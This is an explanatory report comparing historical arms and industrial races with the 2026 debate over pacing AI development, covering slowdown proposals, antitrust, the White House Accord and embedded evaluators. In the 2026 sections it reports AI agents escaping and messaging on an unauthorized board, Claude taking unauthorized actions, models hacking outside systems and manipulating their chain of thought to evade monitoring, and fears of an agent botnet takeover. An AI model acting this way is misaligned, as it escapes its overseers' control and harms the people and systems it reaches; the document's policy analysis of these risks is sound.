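But the United States had given up a weapon that its own advisers considered nearly useless, and it had kept its nuclear weapons. Giving up a technology that might bring a decisive strategic advantage would be much riskier. Luck also played a part, since an escape of smallpox could have been far worse than Sverdlovsk. Keeping the US program would not have removed that danger, and it would have added a second place from which a germ could escape.

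### How quickly Washington learned the truth

Intelligence was poor in all four cases. The table shows roughly how long it took the United States to learn of an important decision by its rival.

| | Rival's decision | When the United States learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German atomic bomb** | No all-out effort (1942) | 1944 | 2 years |
| **Soviet hydrogen bomb** | Begin development (1948) | 1953 | 5 years |
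| **Soviet ICBMs** | Build only a few at first (about 1958) | 1961 | 3 years |
| **Soviet biological weapons** | Expand in secret (early 1970s) | 1989 to 1992 | Over 15 years |

Americans overestimated the German bomb program and the Soviet missile force, but the first Soviet atomic bomb surprised them, and most of them underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program. In the late 1960s, after the embarrassment of the missile gap, American forecasters repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles. Fears of a rival are therefore not always exaggerated. The record supports spending heavily on finding out what a rival has, because in 1961 good information changed the forecasts within months.

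Knowing who gains from an alarm is also not a reliable way to judge whether it is true. The refugee physicists who warned of a German bomb had no product to sell, and they were mistaken about how hard Germany was trying. The Air Force stood to gain from its warnings of a missile gap, which were wrong. American officials had political reasons to accuse the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk, and they were right. When people stand to gain from an alarm, as AI companies do when they warn about China, that is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show whether the alarm is true.

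The Soviet Union is the best test of whether coming second means ruin. It tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a full-scale hydrogen bomb three years after, and it had fewer ICBMs throughout the supposed missile gap. None of these disadvantages destroyed it. Even when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, it could not prevent the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

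Japan is the obvious exception, since it had no atomic bomb and fought an enemy that did, though it was already close to defeat. Someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage could also reply that the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than an AI monopoly might be, because the United States had few bombs at first and its leaders chose not to start another war.

### What an outsider can count

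Verification worked where each side could see what the other was doing. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express in September 2026, points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Other countries could detect the first three kinds from a distance but could not reliably detect underground tests. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. The Biological Weapons Convention covered weapons programs that neither side could see from outside, and the Soviet Union violated it for years.

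Amodei has cited SALT as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself. Sinha objects that nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside, because a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, since a vaccine factory can look much like one that makes germs for war.

The comparison has limits, because large data centers are much easier to monitor than germs. A treaty could therefore limit computing power even if it could not directly limit progress. Amodei concedes, however, that developers might get around limits on inputs. Inspectors inside the labs could see more, which is why proposals in 2026 relied on them.

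AI is also easier to exaggerate than a missile force. The Bulletin article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an AI advance and that its rivals might spend heavily trying to match something impossible. Khrushchev's bluff lasted until satellites could photograph his launch sites. Outsiders can test a released AI model within days, so this kind of bluff would work best for models a lab says it has not released.

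*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) rejects the comparison with weapons more broadly, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, adds that Cold War contests had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit, which AI lacks. A government that wrongly thought it was losing the missile race could learn that it had miscounted, but no similar count could correct the same mistake about AI.

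AI also differs from the weapons programs because private investment leads its development in the United States. Governments ran the weapons programs and could end them by order, as Nixon did with biological weapons. He did not have to persuade shareholders or withdraw a product that millions of customers were buying. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors might expose the secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies.

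## Were such fears borne out in industrial races?

Governments and companies have also feared ruin if they fell behind in a civilian technology. In the 1980s, Americans worried about a Japanese plan for intelligent computers that mattered very little in the end. The United States gave up on supersonic airliners in 1971 and lost little by it. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies built networks for traffic that was years away, and many went bankrupt after the industry crashed in 2000. In the 2010s, Boeing hurried to develop an airliner to match a rival's, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Nokia is the exception, because it fell behind in smartphones after 2007 and lost its whole phone business.

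### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. The machines would run many processors at once and use logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

The best-known American warning came a year later in *The Fifth Generation*, a book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan could take the lead in computing, and much of the world's economic power with it. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold AI software. A 1980s paper put online by the Nautilus Institute (2012) describes "almost unanimous agreement" that the United States had to keep its technical dominance for national security. Its author was worried by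 what Japan had done in other industries, which was reasonable because Japanese companies were already overtaking American ones in memory chips.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced its own program in October 1983. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort to advance machine intelligence. DARPA promised an electronic assistant for pilots to the Air Force, battle management software to the Navy, and self-driving vehicles to the Army.

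Fear of Japan helped DARPA win support, but it was not the only reason for the program. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "certain critical problems in defense". War on the Rocks traces the program to President Reagan's military build-up and to optimism about what computers could do. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold the program to Washington by promising specific applications. His colleague Robert Kahn thought such promises were somewhat futile, because nobody could predict how the technology would develop.

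Neither country got what it had planned. Japan spent more than $400 million and built working parallel computers, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few people wanted specialized ones. The ministry gave the software away. The New York Times reported that the project had the benefit of training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. In the United States, DARPA's program produced useful advances in chips, parallel computing and robotics, but not machine intelligence, as Roland and Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing* (2002).

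American companies went on to dominate personal computer software and the internet, which the Japanese project had not aimed at. The people who raised the alarm were right that AI would become important but wrong about when and which methods would work. A country that won the race of 1982 would have gained very little. Being early can also be a handicap. The New York Times noted that Japan had spent two decades developing high-definition television and was bringing it to market just as digital technology threatened to make its analog system obsolete.

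### Supersonic airliners

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. Najeeb Halaby, who headed the US Federal Aviation Agency, warned President Kennedy that the United States could lose 50,000 jobs and $4 billion in income without a supersonic airliner of its own. On June 4, 1963, Pan American, the leading American international airline, announced that it had taken options on six Concordes. Kennedy announced an American program the next day.

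Boeing won the contract with a design that was larger and faster than Concorde, and airlines reserved 122 of the planes. But the project ran into technical trouble, and opposition grew over its cost, noise and possible effects on the upper atmosphere. President Nixon kept it going in 1969, although most of the officials he asked to review it had doubts. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion.

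The cancellation eliminated jobs in Seattle when Boeing was already laying off tens of thousands of people because airlines were buying fewer planes. Otherwise, the United States lost very little. Pan American gave up its Concorde options in 1973. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the state-owned airlines of Britain and France, whose taxpayers had paid for nearly all of the development. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner was the first to fly, but it carried passengers for only about seven months. Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its 747s, which were slower than Concorde but carried far more people at a much lower cost per seat.

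Concorde did bring Europe some lasting benefits. Its engineers gained experience with electronic flight controls, which the European manufacturer Airbus later used in the A320, the main rival to Boeing's 737. But Airbus did not need to win the supersonic race to build the A320, and losing that race did not cause Boeing to fall behind in ordinary airliners.

The 122 reservations for supersonic planes were a poor guide to demand. A reservation cost little compared with the price of a plane, and each airline had reason to fear that a competitor would offer faster flights, so an airline could reserve a plane without being confident that the plane would make money.

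### Fiber-optic networks

In the late 1990s, many people in business and government believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or about every three months. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, thought this belief had encouraged a rush to invest. He wrote that if the internet really grew 16-fold each year, the first company in a market might have an unbeatable advantage, and so "no price is too high to be the first".

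Odlyzko used simple arithmetic in *Internet growth* to rule this out. Traffic had grown that fast briefly in 1995 and 1996, but if it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have increased almost 17 million times. Even on a generous estimate of 500 million internet users worldwide, each would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day. The evidence suggested that traffic was doubling about once a year.

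In *Off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, an online discussion among network engineers, Odlyzko described how the claim spread. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce attributed it to UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. The department relied on another company's white paper, which credited the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNet. But Odlyzko (2010) explained that between 1997 and 2001 O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were mostly describing the capacity of UUNet's own network. Other people took this as a measure of traffic on the whole internet.

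The error mattered even more because the internet was still a small part of the long-distance network. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* gives each kind of traffic's share of bandwidth at the end of 1997 and its growth rate. The last column of the table shows the result of four years' growth at those rates.

| | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size by end of 2001 (1997 total = 1) |
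|---|---|---|---|
| **Voice calls** | 45% | 10% | 0.66 |
| **Private data networks** | 45% | 40% | 1.73 |
| **Internet** | 10% | 100% | 1.60 |
| **Total** | 100% | | 3.99 |

Total demand grew about fourfold over those years, but capacity grew about 500-fold, because companies laid five times as much fiber and better equipment let each fiber carry about 100 times as much. Even this looked like too little to someone who believed the claim. If internet traffic had doubled every hundred days for four years, it would have grown about 25,000-fold, and the internet alone would have needed 2,500 times the bandwidth of the whole 1997 network.

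Some builders thought that new capacity would create its own demand. Odlyzko tested this idea with records from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States in late 1998, traffic briefly grew faster, then returned to its usual growth rate, which averaged 88% a year.

Investors eventually noticed the gap between capacity and demand, which triggered the crash of 2000, according to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001). WorldCom collapsed in July 2002 in what the Associated Press called the biggest corporate bankruptcy in history. That October, Michael Powell, the industry's chief federal regulator, counted nearly 500,000 lost jobs, more than 60 bankruptcies and a reported $2 trillion in lost market value (*Remarks of Michael K. Powell*, 2002).

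The belief in rapid growth was only one cause of these losses. Powell also blamed fraud, heavy debts and a government policy that had encouraged too many weak companies to enter the market. The lawyer and economist Gregory Sidak, in *The Failure of Good Intentions*, blames WorldCom for misleading its rivals, who could not check its figures because traffic data were secret. Sidak was not a neutral observer, since telecommunications companies had hired him to analyze WorldCom's fraud. He also points out that fiber equipment improved much faster than anyone had expected, which would have left some companies with too much capacity even if their traffic forecasts had been right.

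The networks became useful later, as traffic continued to grow. A University of Minnesota presentation compares the crash to the British railway boom of the 1840s, which also ended badly for investors, though railway traffic and revenue then grew tenfold between 1850 and 1900. But the companies that had rushed to build first did not necessarily benefit. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, a bankrupt network builder that investors had once valued at more than $40 billion.

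### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of the A320 with new engines that would use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing's airliner chief, James Albaugh, told employees the following month that it was hard to find a good business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that Boeing would probably design a new plane instead.

Boeing changed its mind within months and chose to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new plane, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, told the company in spring 2011 that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. An outside analyst estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion.

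That choice led to the fault behind both crashes. The new engines, which were larger and sat in a different position, made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

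Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money and make the plane easier to sell. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

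This goal affected what Boeing built and what it told people. In 2013 managers rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to required simulator training. The same year, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring more scrutiny and training. Boeing later got permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing gave the test result to the regulator, airlines or pilots.

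Managers had a countdown clock in their conference room to keep the schedule in view. To save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing that checked whether changes to the plane's electronics had caused new faults. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. He later recommended that production stop, but Boeing increased it. A MAX crashed in Indonesia that October, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

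Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Democratic staff wrote the account by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, and that Republican members called it partisan. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, contracts and test records. It is harder to say how much of the blame belongs to competition. The committee also faulted the regulator, which had left much of the safety approval to Boeing's own employees. And Boeing had enough money to spend $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so the race with Airbus does not explain why it saved money on testing.

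Competition better explains why Boeing updated an old plane and why it was so determined to avoid simulator training. Its fear of losing customers was justified, because American Airlines ordered 260 planes from Airbus. But Boeing could have survived a few years in second place. Airbus could not have built enough planes for every airline, and many airlines would have had to retrain their pilots to switch manufacturers. Boeing delivered fewer airliners than Airbus every year from 2019 to 2025 and remained in business, even after regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months.

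The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, more than twice what it had expected to save by not designing a new plane. A company in a race can therefore take risks that are bad for itself as well as for the public. This is a reason to doubt that fear of losing business after an accident will make AI labs careful.

### Nokia's phones

When Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones, and the whole company was worth more than €100 billion that year. By 2013 its share of the smartphone market was about 3%, and Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft for €5.4 billion. Microsoft wrote off roughly the full purchase price in 2015 and cut thousands more jobs.

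Nokia had touchscreen phones on sale by the end of 2008, so it was able to copy the device, but it could not copy the apps. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and the first phone running Google's Android went on sale that autumn. Developers wrote apps for the phones that most app buyers owned, and people bought the phones with the best apps. Nokia's older software was hard to write for, and each month of delay made it less attractive to developers and buyers. In February 2011 Nokia's chief executive, Stephen Elop, told employees that they were standing on a burning platform, and that the contest between devices had become a "war of ecosystems".

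Elop was right about the danger, but his response may have made it worse. He announced that Nokia would switch to Microsoft's phone software months before it had such a phone to sell, which gave customers little reason to buy the phones already in the shops. Fear had also hurt Nokia earlier. The management researchers Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed 76 Nokia managers and engineers for a 2016 study. They found that senior managers, afraid of competitors, pressed their staff for quick results, while middle managers, afraid of their bosses, hid how badly the software was going. Nokia needed to move faster, but this pressure made it harder for its leaders to learn what was wrong.

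Samsung was also behind Apple in 2007, but it adopted Android, which Google gave to phone makers for free, and by 2012 it was selling more smartphones than any other company. Android had reached the market more than a year after the iPhone. Coming second was therefore not disastrous for a smartphone maker that could join one of the two successful app ecosystems. Nokia as a whole survived too, because it also made equipment for phone networks.

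### When a company can afford to come second

These cases cannot show how often falling behind is ruinous. Supersonic airliners and the fiber boom are famous because they went badly, and Nokia because it collapsed so completely. Companies that fell behind and recovered attract less attention. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a list of warnings made before anyone knew the outcome, including the forgotten ones. The cases are more useful for studying how falling behind ruins a company and whether the same could happen to an AI lab.

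The fear was misplaced in two of the races because the market was small. In the other three, people wanted the product, and what happened to the trailing company depended largely on how easily customers could switch, whether the product became more useful as more people used it (a network effect), and how quickly a follower could copy the leader. The table compares those three markets with the market for AI models in 2026.

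| | Switching | Network effects | Time to copy the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fiber networks** | Fairly easy | Weak | Short |
| **Airliners** | Slow and costly | Weak | Several years |
| **Smartphones** | Easy at first, harder as people bought apps | Strong | Short for phones, long for apps |
| **AI models** | Mostly easy | Weak so far | Months |

High switching costs protected Boeing when it was behind because it already had customers, but they would make it harder for a new company to win any. AI labs have little of this protection, since a business can often switch models the same day. A lab that falls behind can therefore lose customers quickly, but it can also win them back with its next good model. Switching may become harder as AI agents build up a memory of a company's work and connect to more of its systems.

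Network effects did the most damage to Nokia, and they are weak for AI models. A chatbot does not become much more useful to one person because a neighbor uses it too. Popularity still gives a lab some advantage, since the lab can learn from its users' requests and developers may build tools for the most popular model first. But in 2025 OpenAI and Google adopted Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools, so developers can often use the same tool with several labs' models. A second-place lab can therefore keep up much more easily than Nokia could.

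Followers also copy AI models quickly, and open models are only months behind the best ones. Recursive self-improvement could change this, especially if the leading lab kept its strongest models to itself. No product in the industrial races could design its own successor, so those races are weak evidence about what would happen if AI could.

Until that happens, AI labs look more like the fiber companies than like Nokia. They sell similar products at falling prices and have promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing power years in advance. The fiber companies that failed had mostly kept up with their rivals, but demand grew too slowly to pay their debts. A lab could fail in the same way while still in first place.

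## What came of the 2026 attempts to slow down together?

In early June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that if other developers near the frontier verifiably slowed down, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". It also reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, because AI was speeding up its own development. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the statement as a market leader's offer to halt work on its most lucrative products.

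Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), in Fortune, presented the essay as a call for a global pause, but Anthropic had promised less than that. Anthropic thought a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up", according to a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* explains that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to agree.

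A player in an assurance game would make an offer like Anthropic's, but Anthropic didn't have to give up anything until somebody accepted. If every lab makes the same offer and waits, nobody slows down. There was also no way yet to verify that a rival had slowed down, so in July more than a thousand lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools for this.

The labs did pause some training that summer, but because of accidents with their own models. OpenAI paused for two weeks. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped before the Hugging Face attack and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board. Anthropic suspended some of its own training after Claude took unauthorized actions, to allow time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic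 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce those bars. He was worried partly because OpenAI relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, to detect misbehavior. This method was becoming less reliable as models got better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any.

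Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because it was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He thought the best argument for speed was that powerful AI is needed to defend against other AI. He promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed", but didn't say what would make that necessary. An OpenAI researcher could cite the essay to argue for either slowing down or pressing on.

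### Amodei's three steps

Six days later, Amodei published the most detailed proposal of the year, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

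Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside experts lasting access to its systems, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
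2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The embedded evaluators are the only measure that does not require rivals' consent, and Anthropic committed to them at once. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei promised them desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information, but not findings it disliked. He modeled the arrangement on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

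Infobae objects that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down. That is true, and Amodei did not promise to slow down alone. But Anthropic's June offer depended on verification, and rivals can more easily trust a later promise about speed from a lab that lets outsiders watch its training.

Holland & Knight gives a checkpoint as an example of coordination among labs. Once a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety tests before developing it further. Labs could also limit training compute, the kinds of training they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels of the global step, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause.

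### Slower, but further ahead of China

Amodei wanted the United States to slow down and also to keep a lead over China "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked policymakers to refuse to sell China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the output of American ones without permission.

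These aims are compatible if the United States never needs China's agreement. A country with a longer lead has more room to slow down, much as Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024, and chip controls could delay China more than pacing delays the American labs. The global step is harder because the United States would be asking China to accept limits while trying to hold it back.

Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express, uses Roussel and colleagues' model to make this criticism. He thinks Amodei's plan assumes the model's Subversion outcome, in which China races while the United States holds back. In the model, a laggard stops racing if it becomes more afraid of catastrophe. Yet Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently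 in second place. He proposes threatening trade restrictions to bring China into an agreement that binds both countries.

The American labs might be able to slow down without a deal. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, has argued that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead. If the American labs made only six months of progress in a year while Chinese labs kept their present pace, the Chinese labs would almost catch up.

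But the speed of Chinese labs depends partly on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They learn from American models, copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy similar training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that China is now six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind without an American lead to follow. If American labs slowed down, the gap would narrow, and Chinese labs would have less to copy and would slow down too.

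ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American labs' computing power or their use of automated research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases might not shrink it at all, since Chinese labs would get each new model later. The United States also has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. These estimates are uncertain, and stolen models or secrets would reduce the benefit of delaying a release, but they give serious reason to doubt that any American slowdown would put China in the lead.

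### Support from rivals, refusal from governments

The heads of Anthropic's main rivals responded within hours. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) connects the timing to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a few days earlier. Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the evaluators but did not want a handful of organizations to control oversight.

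*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed. Huang thinks each company is responsible for its own products. If a company is not confident that a product is safe, he said, "then don't release it" (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). Following this advice would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because about 95% of the agents that escaped were running a research model that OpenAI had not released.

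President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Altman suggested in reply that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to preserve American dominance. That is an objection to chip controls and to China's exclusion from making the rules. It does not show how Beijing would respond to an offer for both countries to slow down on equal terms, which Amodei had not clearly made.

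With both governments opposed, the executives' support committed them to very little. The parts of the plan that would slow AI depended on a law, a legal waiver or a treaty, so an executive could sincerely endorse all of them and keep building at full speed.

### Why an agreement on speed may be illegal

Some agreements between competitors are illegal under US law even when their purpose is good. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts judge some agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Others, including price fixing and limits on output, are illegal "per se", regardless of any benefits.

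A promise by rival labs to develop AI more slowly looks like a limit on output. If limiting output were its only purpose, a court would probably strike it down, whatever the safety reasons. Holland & Knight thinks labs would face much less legal risk if they agreed to invest jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable. An existing law that encourages joint research would give them some protection.

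That safer agreement leaves out the shared rule on speed that labs in a prisoner's dilemma need. Joint research could still help in an assurance game if it convinced each lab that the others took the danger seriously.

Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate or to waive antitrust restrictions. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. Labs can work with evaluators, share research or slow down on their own without one, but a joint speed limit would have to wait.

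On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim may be unsound, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even talk of a slowdown.

Others doubted the motive for the request. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify which safety information labs may share, though it might not protect a bare agreement to slow down.

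A law that set the same limit for every lab would avoid most of the problem, because the labs would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", partly because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Such regulation depended on Trump and Congress.

### The White House Accord

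The White House produced a one-page voluntary agreement instead of a law. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes it as voluntary.

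The companies promised four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes in full:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. It also makes sure they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
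- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses the same controls.
- **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the company's teams and from the outside auditor.

These are useful checks, especially since the Accord covers training as well as release. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the signatories did not agree on a common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. They promised only to meet regularly and develop standards.

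The Accord also has no penalties and no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. A company that breaks the Accord risks damage to its reputation and perhaps stricter rules later, since the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, OpenAI announced more independent AI products, including a personal assistant. During Altman's presentation, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team can do little if executives ignore it, so the Accord's value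 depends heavily on the auditors and directors.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Critics on the left and right suspected that Amodei was protecting his company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush new companies while Anthropic and OpenAI could easily afford them. Sinha mentions the economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* argues that industries generally acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This would answer Trump's question about why an industry might ask for rules.

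Anthropic's position in the race strengthens the suspicion. Karpf observes that the company was winning when Amodei called for a slower pace, and a limit that holds every lab to the same speed tends to preserve the existing ranking. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and concludes that somebody outside the industry should set the pace.

Supporters of pacing have a partial reply. Amodei's proposal covers frontier companies, so a small company that builds an app on someone else's model would not have to meet its requirements. A startup trying to build a frontier model would have to meet them, but it could cause the same catastrophe as a large lab. Fewer competitors also make the race safer in Gan's model and in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. These arguments do little to address concerns about a few companies controlling a powerful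 technology, and they do not settle how to treat developers of open models.

A company can also benefit from a rule that is good for the public. The details of a rule are a better way to judge regulatory capture than the motives of the person proposing it. For example, a limit that rose only for companies with existing licenses would favor incumbents, while a safety test that any developer could take would favor them less.

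*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump and makes the national objection that the plan would help China. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that it would help China less than it appears to. But a long slowdown could still use up a lead of six or seven months, and even a lead that short might matter a great deal if recursive self-improvement took off.

### The evaluators arrive

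Embedding evaluators was the only promise the labs could keep without a waiver or a treaty, and by December both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun doing it.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted a ban on evaluators that have other significant business with the labs or whose pay depends on what they find.

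Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, and on October 15 it announced that six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR had started work with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

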